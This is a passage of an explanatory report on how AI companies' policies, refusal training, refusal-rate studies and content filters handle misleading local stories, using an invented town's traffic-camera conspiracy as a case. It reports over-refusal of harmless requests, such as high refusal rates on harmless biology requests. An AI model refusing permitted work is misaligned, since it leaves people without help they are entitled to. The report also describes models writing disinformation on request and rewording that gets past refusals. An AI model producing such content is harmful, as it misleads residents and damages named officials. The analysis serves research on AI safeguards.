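To apply the rules, this section treats the invented town as a real place, where a false story could harm the council and a consultant and mislead residents. Four users each ask for a different kind of text about the traffic filters. The judgements below are interpretations of the published rules, and the companies might decide differently.

The first user wants an opinion piece that calls the cameras intrusive and the fines unfair, and argues that the council should publish the consultant's contract. None of the three usage policies forbids this. If the piece also presents the secret plan as fact, it breaks Anthropic's rule on misleading information and probably its rule on conspiratorial narratives, since it accuses a particular council. It also breaks Google's rule if the writer knows there is no evidence for the plan.

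An acceptable opinion piece can also become a violation without any change to its argument, for example if the resident falsely signs it as a retired police officer or posts it under forty invented names. Anthropic explicitly bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", and OpenAI could treat the posts as deceit. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but its help article defines only campaigning, so a residents' group cannot tell from it whether an honest letter urging councillors to scrap the filters would count as lobbying. OpenAI presumably does not want to stop people from writing to their council, and it could make this clear by defining the term.

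The second user asks for a short story in which the plan exists and the mayor confesses to it. All three policies allow this. Google can make an exception for artistic work. OpenAI has no rule about fiction, but a story does not deceive readers who know it is a story. Anthropic makes an exception for disclosed fiction in its rule on impersonation, but not in its rule on misleading information. An exception there is hardly necessary, because a story labelled as fiction does not mislead anyone about a real event. If the user then extracts the mayor's confession and posts it unchanged as a leaked transcript, doing so breaks the rules of all three companies.

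The third user wants satire, perhaps a council press release announcing that residents must apply for a permit to visit their grandmothers. Anthropic protects satire that is "clearly disclosed", but much deadpan humour depends on readers noticing the absurdity unaided. Google's rule covers impersonation only if it is undisclosed and intended to deceive, so an unlabelled parody that is obviously absurd should pass. Anthropic also forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real official, which affects satirists who invent quotations. That rule has no exception for satire, although its wording would not cover a joke that nobody could mistake for a real statement. People may also share a screenshot of the press release without its label, so some readers may believe it even though the satirist followed the rules.

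The fourth user wants a fake local news report that carries the name of a nonexistent newspaper, quotes an invented whistleblower and reveals the secret plan. Anthropic forbids this in several places, including its rules on misleading information and fake media outlets. OpenAI's ban on deceit also covers it, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to a prohibition on deception about the origin of AI-generated content. Google's rule on governmental processes probably applies, since the report makes misleading claims about how a council made a decision.

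Even the fake report could have honest uses, such as a class exercise in spotting unsupported claims or a prop in a film. Google's exceptions for educational and artistic work seem to cover these uses, and Anthropic's exception for disclosed fiction might too. Applying these exceptions is difficult for a model because a teacher and a hoaxer can send the same request. Anthropic says its policy focuses on how people use its products, but a model writes the text before anyone uses it and usually cannot check how it is used afterward.

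### Between the election rules and the health rules

The most specific rules protect elections and health, and a misleading story about local planning often involves neither. OpenAI's campaigning rule doesn't cover a vote by councillors on a traffic scheme, although it would apply if the town held a referendum on the scheme. Health rules would cover a false claim that the traffic filters cause lung disease, but not the claim that officials plan to confine people.

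Some of the broader wording covers planning. Anthropic's rule on misleading information includes regulations and procedures, and its election section also mentions misleading information about "policies" in "political and electoral contexts". It is unclear whether the context must be both political and electoral. Google's phrase "governmental or democratic processes" can cover a council decision even when no election is near. A story about the secret plan therefore seldom falls outside the policies altogether, and more often falls under a general ban on deception without examples, which gives the people applying it less guidance.

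The gap is clearer in the measures companies take alongside their rules. For the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to show official voting information and live vote counts, and it began turning requested images of election interference into cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for evidence. Anthropic tests its models with 600 election-related requests. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two recent Claude models responded appropriately to these requests at least 99.8 per cent of the time. These measures and results don't show how the same models handle requests about local issues, such as a town's traffic cameras.

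Figures on real use have the same limit. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002 per cent, or roughly five conversations in a sample of that size. That figure is reassuring about elections, if imprecise. But Anthropic counted breaches of its election rules, not misleading stories in general, so a user who had Claude write up the secret plan would probably not have been among the five.

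### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. It removed the persuasion category when it revised the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading of deception "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". But an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release.

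OpenAI replaced the persuasion category with the Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and usage restrictions on campaigning and lobbying. The anonymous researcher was right that the tests are difficult, since a laboratory study may reveal little about how a model affects a real town. But a high score under the old framework could have delayed a release, while a usage policy applies only once customers have the model.

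OpenAI has since revised its usage policies twice, in October 2025 and October 2026. The changes that took effect this November mainly concern model training, children and high-stakes decisions, not persuasion.

### What EU law adds

European law fills only part of the gap. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. This risk involves distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so one article about a small town is unlikely to qualify.

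Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required disclosure that a text is AI-generated when anyone publishes it professionally to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A website that automatically publishes reports about the secret plan would have to label them. An editor who reads and approves the same reports would not, and neither would a resident who posts them privately. The label shows that AI generated the text but does not indicate whether the story is true.

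### The argument over how wide the rules should be

Anthropic's policy used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained this had limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and that Anthropic replaced the ban with rules against deception, disruption and voter targeting. This is one argument for narrow rules, because a wide ban on misleading political stories could do similar damage, particularly to people with ordinary objections to a traffic scheme.

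Companies also have reasons to avoid ruling on political disputes. Bernard describes accusations from the American right that AI models are biased against conservatives, which make any work on elections fraught. A company that decided whether critics of the filters were being misleading would be taking a side in a local argument with very little local knowledge. It would also have little public agreement to rely on. In August 2025, OpenAI compared people's judgements with rankings based on its Model Spec and found that the two matched about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

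Anthropic's rule on conspiratorial narratives does not mention falsity, so a strict reading could cover a reporter who correctly alleges a conspiracy. For example, a reporter who wrote in the first weeks of the Bridgegate affair that the traffic study was a cover story would have been accusing named people of a secret plan, against the official account and without much proof. Perhaps "conspiratorial" is meant to exclude well-founded suspicion, but it would be better to write that into the rule.

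People who want wider rules can reply that the present boundaries are hard to justify. A misleading story about a council vote on traffic filters can do much the same harm as one about a ballot measure on them. The abuse and death threats in the Oxford case, for example, were not set off by an election. Elections deserve some extra protection because they have a fixed date and are difficult to rerun, so a correction may come too late. That is a reason to act faster during elections, but it does not explain why a company should have clear rules for the ballot measure story and only a general ban for the council vote story.

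Possible wider rules would also burden honest users to different degrees. Adding local government to the examples under an existing ban on deception would burden them very little. Removing the requirement of intent would burden them much more, because it would expose sincere believers and reporters with incomplete evidence to enforcement. Rules against fake identities and hidden sponsorship avoid most of the free-expression problem, since a company can enforce them without deciding who is right about the cameras. They would cover the invented newspaper and the forty invented residents, but not a misleading article that its writer signs with a real name.

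## Refusal training and how often models decline

A company that wants its model to refuse requests for fake news reports needs refusal training, because a usage policy does not change how the model writes. Without that training, the model will most likely continue a request for an article by writing the article.

### Examples, comparisons and a penalty

Companies usually start by having people or another model write good replies to a large set of requests, including some refusals. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. If many of the replies are refusals to write articles claiming that vaccines contain microchips, the model becomes more likely to decline similar requests.

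An example shows one good answer but not how much better it is than another, so companies also use preference comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one according to written guidelines. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula links the scores to the choices:

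P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is a constant of about 2.718. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If a refusal scores 2 and a misleading article scores 0, the refusal should win about 88 per cent of the comparisons. Software adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the judges' choices.

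In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can damage the chat model, which may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, or towards apologizing for everything. Companies therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, meaning the chat model as it was before this stage:

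score = r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

The score for answering request x with text y is the reward for that answer minus beta times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability now divided by its probability in the starting model. The company chooses beta, and a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour.

As an invented example, suppose the starting model has only two possible replies to a request, and it refuses 20 per cent of the time and writes the article 80 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the article. The best average score comes from multiplying each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a β of 0.5, the trained model refuses about 65 per cent of the time, and with a β of 0.25, about 93 per cent. But if the reward model gives both replies the same score, the probabilities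 stay at 20 and 80 per cent whatever β is. Training therefore discourages a misleading article only if the people or models scoring it detect that it misleads.

Even after training, a model can refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about the "genetic integrity" of human groups. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and in 3 of 20 in another. It sometimes refused and sometimes gave a score even at a temperature of zero, where its answers should hardly vary.

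### Reasoning over a policy and answering in part

Developers have been moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. OpenAI's version is the best documented. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained GPT-5 and how the method differs from the one used for an earlier model, o3.

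Both methods teach the model to reason over a written policy. Software attaches the relevant policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it, and a model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so the new model learns to recall the policy on its own. This should help with original misleading narratives, because a policy can describe a kind of story that nobody has written yet.

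For o3, the choice was between complying and refusing. GPT-5 learned a third option, which OpenAI calls a safe completion: a partial answer that leaves out the harmful detail. When it does refuse, it should give a short reason and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, another scores how helpful it is on the same scale, and the reward is the product:

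reward = helpfulness × safety

Unsafe answers score zero even when they are helpful, and safe but curt refusals score low. The table applies the formula to a request for an article that uses the invented town's seven true statements to imply a secret plan. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misleading article, if the grader notices the unsupported conclusion | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
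| The same article, if the grader misses it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| An accurate article about the cameras and the consultant's contract | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A grader that works properly will rate the accurate article higher. But if it only checks the seven statements and finds them true, training will favour the misleading article.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The roughly 9,000 test requests covered topics such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but the researchers do not list misleading stories among these topics.

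It is also unclear what a safe partial answer to such a request would be. A model can make an answer about explosives safer by leaving out the quantities, but a conspiracy story is no more honest without its details. The QAnon messages that GPT-3 imitated in 2021 contained hardly any checkable claims, and their vagueness was part of their appeal. If a model removes statement 8, the only false one, but keeps the other seven in their suggestive order, readers may still draw the false conclusion.

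### What sets off a refusal

Yuan and colleagues show how much refusals can depend on the apparent intent of a request. They sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, which it could infer only from the wording of the request.

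A request for disinformation may be recognizable because it names a famous hoax, asks for something fake, or mentions a subject or person that came up often in safety training. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the eight models they tested were more likely to decline false stories about health, religion and crime, and stories that named politicians such as Barack Obama or Volodymyr Zelensky. A request about the invented town's traffic cameras contains none of these signs unless the user adds one. The mayor is unknown, and a user who wants to mislead people has no reason to say so.

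An early comparison of two chatbots suggested that the topic affects whether a chatbot declines. In 2023, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organization that supports democracy, tested ChatGPT and Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. *ChatGPT vs. Bard*, by Saab and Giannaccini, describes the tests, which covered four narratives: that global elites want to abolish private property, that vaccines cause autism, that aircraft spread chemicals to control the climate, and the "great replacement", which alleges a plot to replace native populations with immigrants. The testers first asked both chatbots to explain each theory, and both debunked it. They then asked for articles, blog posts and social media posts supporting it.

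Both chatbots kept refusing on vaccines and the great replacement, but they refused less reliably on the other two topics. ChatGPT wrote a complete article about the elites' supposed plans, with a disclaimer in the first paragraph, and a social media post about chemtrails with hashtags and emojis. Overall, ChatGPT produced misleading content in four out of five attempts, and Bard did so once.

Saab and Giannaccini thought the chatbots resisted better on topics that fact-checkers had covered more, because the training text would contain more corrections. That may be right, but fact-checkers have also been debunking claims about chemical trails for years. The companies may instead have paid more attention to vaccines and racist theories because these do more harm. The test used only 20 prompts across four languages, and each narrative in the published examples appears in only one language,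 so an apparent difference between topics could be due to language. Both chatbots have changed greatly since then, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

Some services now refuse much more firmly to repeat well-known false claims. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chat services in November 2025, sending each one 30 direct requests for health disinformation. The requests covered well-known claims, such as that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced no disinformation, while Copilot and Meta AI each produced it 14 times and Grok 19 times. Copilot had rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so a safeguard can also get worse when a company updates its product. Even on these well-known topics,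 rewording the request got past refusals on four of the six services.

### Invented accusations and local voting rumours

Tests with famous hoaxes don't show how models respond when the false claim is new. Williams and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). They tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, with 2,200 requests that could serve a disinformation campaign in Britain.

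Half the requests concerned voting in 50 randomly chosen towns, such as a request for a false report that the election date had changed. The other half concerned 50 members of Parliament and mostly involved made-up accusations, such as the misuse of campaign funds. For each, the researchers asked for the parts of a small influence operation: a news item, a profile for a fake account, a post complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. They did not try to get round refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into four groups, and in a hand-checked sample of 100 it identified refusals with 96 per cent accuracy.

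Only three of the 13 models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10 per cent of requests in either half.

| Response | Accusations against MPs | Local voting rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| "Soft refusal": an answer that avoids doing what the user wanted | 17.5% | 21.4% |
| Everything else: compliance or incoherent text | 70.1% | 71.8% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two, so the true compliance rate is somewhat lower than 70 per cent. Much of the shortfall came from weak models. The five oldest produced 83.5 per cent of all soft refusals and incoherent answers, and at least some of these models probably seemed to resist the request because they failed to follow it.

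The three models that refused did so more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour MP. The accusations were equally baseless in every case, so something other than falsity caused the differences.

These requests were milder than a request for a full conspiracy story. The news items were two sentences long, and an account profile for a resident of a town is not misleading in itself. Williams and colleagues doubt that training alone can stop influence operations, because much of the text such operations need looks innocent. They do not argue that the models should have refused every request.

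They also tested whether people could tell the models' text from human writing. In three experiments with 780 British participants each, every participant tried to identify which items came from a model and which from people, in a set with equal numbers of both. Participants took the text of nine of the 13 models for human writing more than half the time. Llama 3's text was taken for human writing most often, at 62 per cent, followed by Gemini's at 59 per cent, and both rates were higher than the average for text that people had written. Participants were better at spotting model-written text about a changed voting date in London than about MPs. Education made no measurable difference. The experiments did not test whether anyone believed the stories.

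### Differences between models and languages

Models differ widely in how often they comply with requests to write up known falsehoods. Leite and colleagues gave eight models 324 false narratives, taken mostly from fact-checkers' collections, in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. They counted only fluent articles that carried no warning. When the requests did not specify an audience, Grok-2 produced such an article 98 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 84 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52 per cent. The averages for the four languages ranged only from 76 per cent in English to 81 per cent in Portuguese.

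*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups and Social-Media Platforms* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models in ten languages, mostly Central European. It used six known false narratives, including claims that the Bucha massacre was staged and that cannabis kills cancer. Each model wrote 1,080 texts, half supporting a narrative and half opposing it, tailored to different audiences and social networks. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each text contained a refusal or a disclaimer. The table shows eight of the models tested.

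| Model | Refusals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0% | 10% |

These percentages include requests for texts arguing against a narrative, which a model has no reason to refuse, and count partial refusals as half. Assuming every refusal was of a request for disinformation, Llama 3.1 70B refused at most 64 per cent of those requests and Llama 3.3 70B at most 2 per cent. In both the Llama and the Gemma pairs, the newer model refused far less often than the older one of the same size. Gemma 3 added disclaimers instead, which are a weak safeguard because a user can delete them.

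English texts contained the most refusals, at 19 per cent, followed by Ukrainian at 13 per cent and German at 11 per cent. Hungarian had the fewest, at 5 per cent. Almost a third of the texts outside English and German contained irrelevant or garbled material, so a user who avoids a refusal by writing in Hungarian may still not get a good article. Some models also supported narratives they were meant to oppose, and such texts were about as common as those that opposed the narrative as intended. Macko suspects that the wording of the requests favoured the narratives.

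In *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found wider gaps between languages when native speakers judged the answers. They collected 440 requests based on false claims that had circulated in eight parts of the world in 2025, from the United States to Nepal, and translated each into eight languages. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B complied least often in English. Llama complied with more than 97 per cent of the requests in Nepali, whichever region they concerned. In English, it complied with 68 per cent of those about the United States.

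Another experiment by Khan and colleagues is more relevant to new stories. They replaced the country, city or politician in each claim with others from 195 countries, which must have created thousands of claims that nobody had ever made. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the English article for about 66 per cent of claims about the United States and 83 per cent of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, though the correlation was modest (−0.36). Khan and colleagues used the index as a rough stand-in for how much of a model's training text is about a country. If they are right, a small town that rarely appears in the training text would get less protection than a capital city. But the model may also have lacked the information to judge whether a report from Eswatini was false, and declining every unfamiliar report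 would make it useless to local journalists.

### Agents told to promote 540 invented claims

The most direct evidence on newly invented claims comes from a simulation in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, published in October 2026. Yu, Wang and colleagues wrote 540 false claims about things that do not exist, such as a Xiaomi fitness band called Rowan, and searched the web to make sure that no real thing matched. No fact-checker or training text could have covered these claims.

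Yu and colleagues then set up small social networks of AI agents, models that act in a simulation without a person directing each step. In the main experiments, the researchers instructed one of the six agents to believe the claim and persuade the others of it. This agent sent the others messages and published articles of 200 to 300 words on a simulated web. The researchers tested ten models in this role and counted how often the first article was an explicit refusal.

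| Model | Refusals out of 540 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, four Qwen3 models and two Llama models | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 (2.4%) |

The models wrote these articles even though they accepted few of the claims as true. When Yu and colleagues asked each model directly whether it accepted, rejected or was uncertain about each claim, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 0.2 per cent, yet GPT-5.5 wrote an article for all 540 claims.

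The instructions cast the agent as a participant in an online discussion with an opinion to defend, which resembles a debating exercise. They never mentioned that the claims were false or that anyone meant to deceive. A model that recognized the simulation would have had even less reason to refuse. The compliance rates of 98 and 100 per cent therefore don't show that these models would write up the invented town's secret plan as often.

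The claims were also mostly harmless. They came from eight fields, including entertainment, mathematics, commerce and science, but not politics. Many were trivial, such as a new member joining a pop group, and a quarter were impossible, such as the existence of a largest prime number. Hardly any accused a real person or institution of wrongdoing. Many users would find a model fussy if it declined to praise an imaginary wristband, although commercial falsehoods can do damage too. Yu and colleagues cite a case from March 2026 in which paid services posted many articles about a nonexistent wristband on the Chinese web, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

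Two details of the method could have lowered the number of refusals counted. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 to help draft the claims, so the list may favor claims that those models would write about. They also counted only explicit refusals of the first article, which leaves out hedged articles and anything an agent declined later. The result still shows that being false and new is not enough to make a current model refuse a claim, at least when the model has a role to play and the claim looks harmless. The secret plan would add an accusation against a council, which some models might treat as a warning sign, but this experiment did not test that.

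### Refusing honest requests

Training a model to refuse more can also make it decline harmless requests. Williams and colleagues included 50 harmless questions about elections in their test. Llama 2 and Gemma, which refused many of the disinformation requests, also declined some of the harmless questions. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered all 50. Gemini did so despite refusing a fair number of the disinformation requests, so the two kinds of refusal do not always occur together. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral sensibly declined a harmless question because they lacked up-to-date information.

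Over-refusal can be far worse in fields where companies are more cautious. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 92 per cent of the time on 12 harmless biology research requests, each sent five times. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1 per cent of the whole set, which included more sensitive requests. Twelve requests is a very small sample, and biology is a poor guide to how Claude handles a request for an opinion piece about traffic cameras. The result does show that a newer, more capable model can still wrongly refuse harmless requests at a high rate.

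False refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion and disability, and asked them to do routine tasks such as judging whether a text was polite. Some personas led some models to refuse more often, but the effect was smaller in more capable models. The researchers think earlier work had overestimated it.

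How often a model declines also depends on how people access it. In the test with the pseudo-scientific claim, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 runs on its public website. The same version gave the claim 25 points every time when the researchers used the API that Anthropic provides for other companies' software. Refusal rates measured through one may therefore be wrong for the other, and a model's training can explain only part of what users experience.

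Harmless questions about elections are an easy test of over-refusal because they look nothing like requests for disinformation. A harder test would use the invented town. Testers could repeatedly send a model both the shopkeeper's complaint about the fines and the request for an article implying a secret plan. If the model refused both equally often, the company could not tell from the refusal rate whether the model can recognize a misleading story.

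## Why filters catch known falsehoods more easily than new stories

When a model writes a misleading article instead of refusing, a content filter can still block the article. A company can add or change a filter without retraining the model. Filters can sort a text by type of harm, compare it with known falsehoods, or check its claims against evidence.

### Sorting by type of harm

A category filter is usually a language model trained to recognize a fixed list of harms. OpenAI offers developers a free one that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, where a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in that category. Developers decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI advises against using them to block text automatically, since even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful.

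Llama Guard 4, the filter described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates. When it checks an answer, it also uses the user's request as context.

| Filter | Categories | Closest to misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, divided into 13 categories | None |
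| Llama Guard 4 | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, abuse of code interpreters | Defamation and elections |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Violence, weapons, drugs, threats, profanity, malware, privacy, manipulation, fraud and others | "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" |
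| Anthropic's sample list for developers | Child exploitation, hate, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, non-violent crimes and others | "Conspiracy Theories" |

OpenAI's tool would probably give low scores in every category to both an article about the invented town's secret plan and one claiming that the Earth is flat, because neither contains violence, sex or instructions for a crime. The tool has no category for false content, so it makes no difference whether the falsehood is old or new. OpenAI may well run other filters on ChatGPT itself, but a developer who relies on this one has no protection against either article.

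Llama Guard has two categories in which falsity matters. The elections category covers incorrect information about how, when and where people vote, so it doesn't cover a council's decision on traffic cameras. The defamation category covers content about a living person that is "verifiably false" and likely to injure their reputation. It might apply if the article accuses the consultant by name, but nobody has verified that the accusation is false, and Llama Guard cannot search for evidence.

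The other two lists do have a category for conspiracy theories. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* groups them with politics and misinformation. Anthropic includes them in a sample list for developers who want Claude to moderate comments on their own sites, and its example of a comment to block is the well-known claim that 5G phones control people. The sample list does not describe the filters on Claude itself.

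Developers can easily add a missing category. They can rewrite Llama Guard's categories, and NVIDIA advertises that its model can enforce a safety policy written by the customer. A company could write a rule against stories that accuse officials of a secret plan without evidence, but the filter would have to determine from the text alone whether there is evidence. A history of Watergate, a fact-check of the Oxford story and a reporter's well-founded allegation all mention secret plans too.

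Experiments suggest that misinformation detectors often rely on superficial features. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) compared a standard collection of vaccine misinformation with test sets in which only factual knowledge separated the true texts from the false ones. Performance fell by up to 39.8 per cent on the new sets, to only slightly better than guessing. Detectors trained on one collection also did much worse on others. A larger model with more knowledge should do better on facts about the world, but that knowledge would not cover an invented town.

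### Matching a text with recorded falsehoods

Claim matching avoids the problem of judging truth, because a fact-checker has already done it. The software needs only to decide whether a new text makes the same claim as one in the database. The rule is:

flag text x if the largest value of sim(x, cᵢ) is at least τ

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the recorded false claims, sim is a measure of similarity, and τ (tau) is a threshold chosen in advance. To measure similarity, software commonly turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

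sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the database contains the claim that Oxford will confine residents to six zones, and its embedding is (3, 4). A rewording of that claim has the embedding (4, 3), and the claim about the invented town's secret plan has the embedding (5, 0). All three lists have a length of 5.

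| Compared with the Oxford claim | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the Oxford claim | (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 | 0.96 |
| The invented town's secret plan | (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.88, the filter flags the rewording and passes the secret plan. That figure comes from *FACTors* (2025), which looked for claims that several organizations had fact-checked. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of claims by hand and found that 95 per cent of those scoring above 0.88 were the same claim. They then applied the threshold to their whole collection, where it grouped 7,327 fact-checks into 2,977 claims, and accepted that some matches would be wrong and others would be missed.

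A company could lower the threshold to 0.6 to catch the story about the invented town, but the filter would then flag many other texts about traffic cameras, perhaps including the shopkeeper's complaint about fines. The flag on the invented story would also be based on a fact-check about Oxford, which isn't evidence of what a different council has planned.

Some systems compare claims with a language model instead of a similarity score. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), models wrote the matching instructions themselves. In one version, two statements do not match if they describe different events, people or outcomes. Under this sensible definition, a secret plan in a new town does not match the one in Oxford.

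The Database of Known Fakes holds claims debunked by organizations such as Snopes. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that searches this database using the first 100 characters of a text as a stand-in for its title. The tool shows the user any match that scores above 40 on its own scale, with a link to the original fact-check. A second component compares a longer part of the text with other fact-checking databases. The user then decides whether the fact-check applies. If the tool finds no match, the user learns only that these databases contain nothing similar.

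Matching therefore works only after somebody has published a correction. In the Oxford case, people had shared the article about the six zones thousands of times by then. No correction exists for an article that a chat model has just written about a plan nobody has alleged before.

### Matching plots instead of claims

In both the Oxford story and the invented town's story, officials use traffic cameras as cover for confining people. A filter that matched plots could connect the two stories even though their claims differ. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with climate change denial in *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*.

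One system for finding narratives works like a search engine. An analyst types in a narrative's core message, such as "carbon dioxide is good because it is plant food", and the system ranks a collection of texts by how well they fit it. Ordinary search has trouble with this because two texts can support the same narrative with hardly a word in common. For example, one text in the collection claims that no vegetation could exist without carbon dioxide, and another argues at length that rising carbon dioxide has been good for trees in the Amazon.

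To bridge the gap, a language model first writes ten short texts that express the narrative. The system then looks for real texts that resemble those ten. In the most successful version, the model also sees summaries of themes that other software has found in a separate set of texts, without being told which narratives to look for. (Gemma 3 27B, the open-weight model that wrote many of the texts, did not refuse once in 170 requests, in keeping with the low refusal rate that Macko measured for it.)

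The usual score for this kind of ranking is mean average precision. For each relevant text, it takes the share of relevant texts among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares for each narrative. If the only two relevant texts rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is about 0.83. The final score is the mean across all narratives. The main test used 2,904 texts and 17 narratives.

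| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.080 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.299 |
| Model-written examples, with theme summaries | 0.494 |

This is a large improvement, but at a score of 0.494, many irrelevant texts still rank among the relevant ones. Scores were lower for narratives that people express in many different ways. Keyword search scored 63.4 per cent lower on the more varied half of the narratives than on the less varied half, and the best method scored 32.7 per cent lower. On two smaller collections, the new method had little or no advantage over plain embeddings.

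For the narrative that clean energy won't work, the software mistakenly produced a summary that argued for technological solutions. Upravitelev and colleagues explain that the software groups texts by topic, and people who promote solar panels use much the same vocabulary as people who criticize them. This error would be serious in a filter, which could confuse an article alleging the secret plan with one debunking it.

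The system also needs an analyst to notice a narrative and describe it. This may become less of an obstacle, because the automatic summaries agreed at least broadly with the experts' categories for 11 of the 17 narratives. Matching by plot is probably the most promising way to extend a database of known falsehoods to new stories, since models mostly produce variations of old plots. But a filter that matched plots would also flag true stories, such as Bridgegate.

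### Seven supported claims out of eight

A filter can also check a text directly. Software splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each one and gives each a verdict. A simple overall score is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

score = supported claims / all claims

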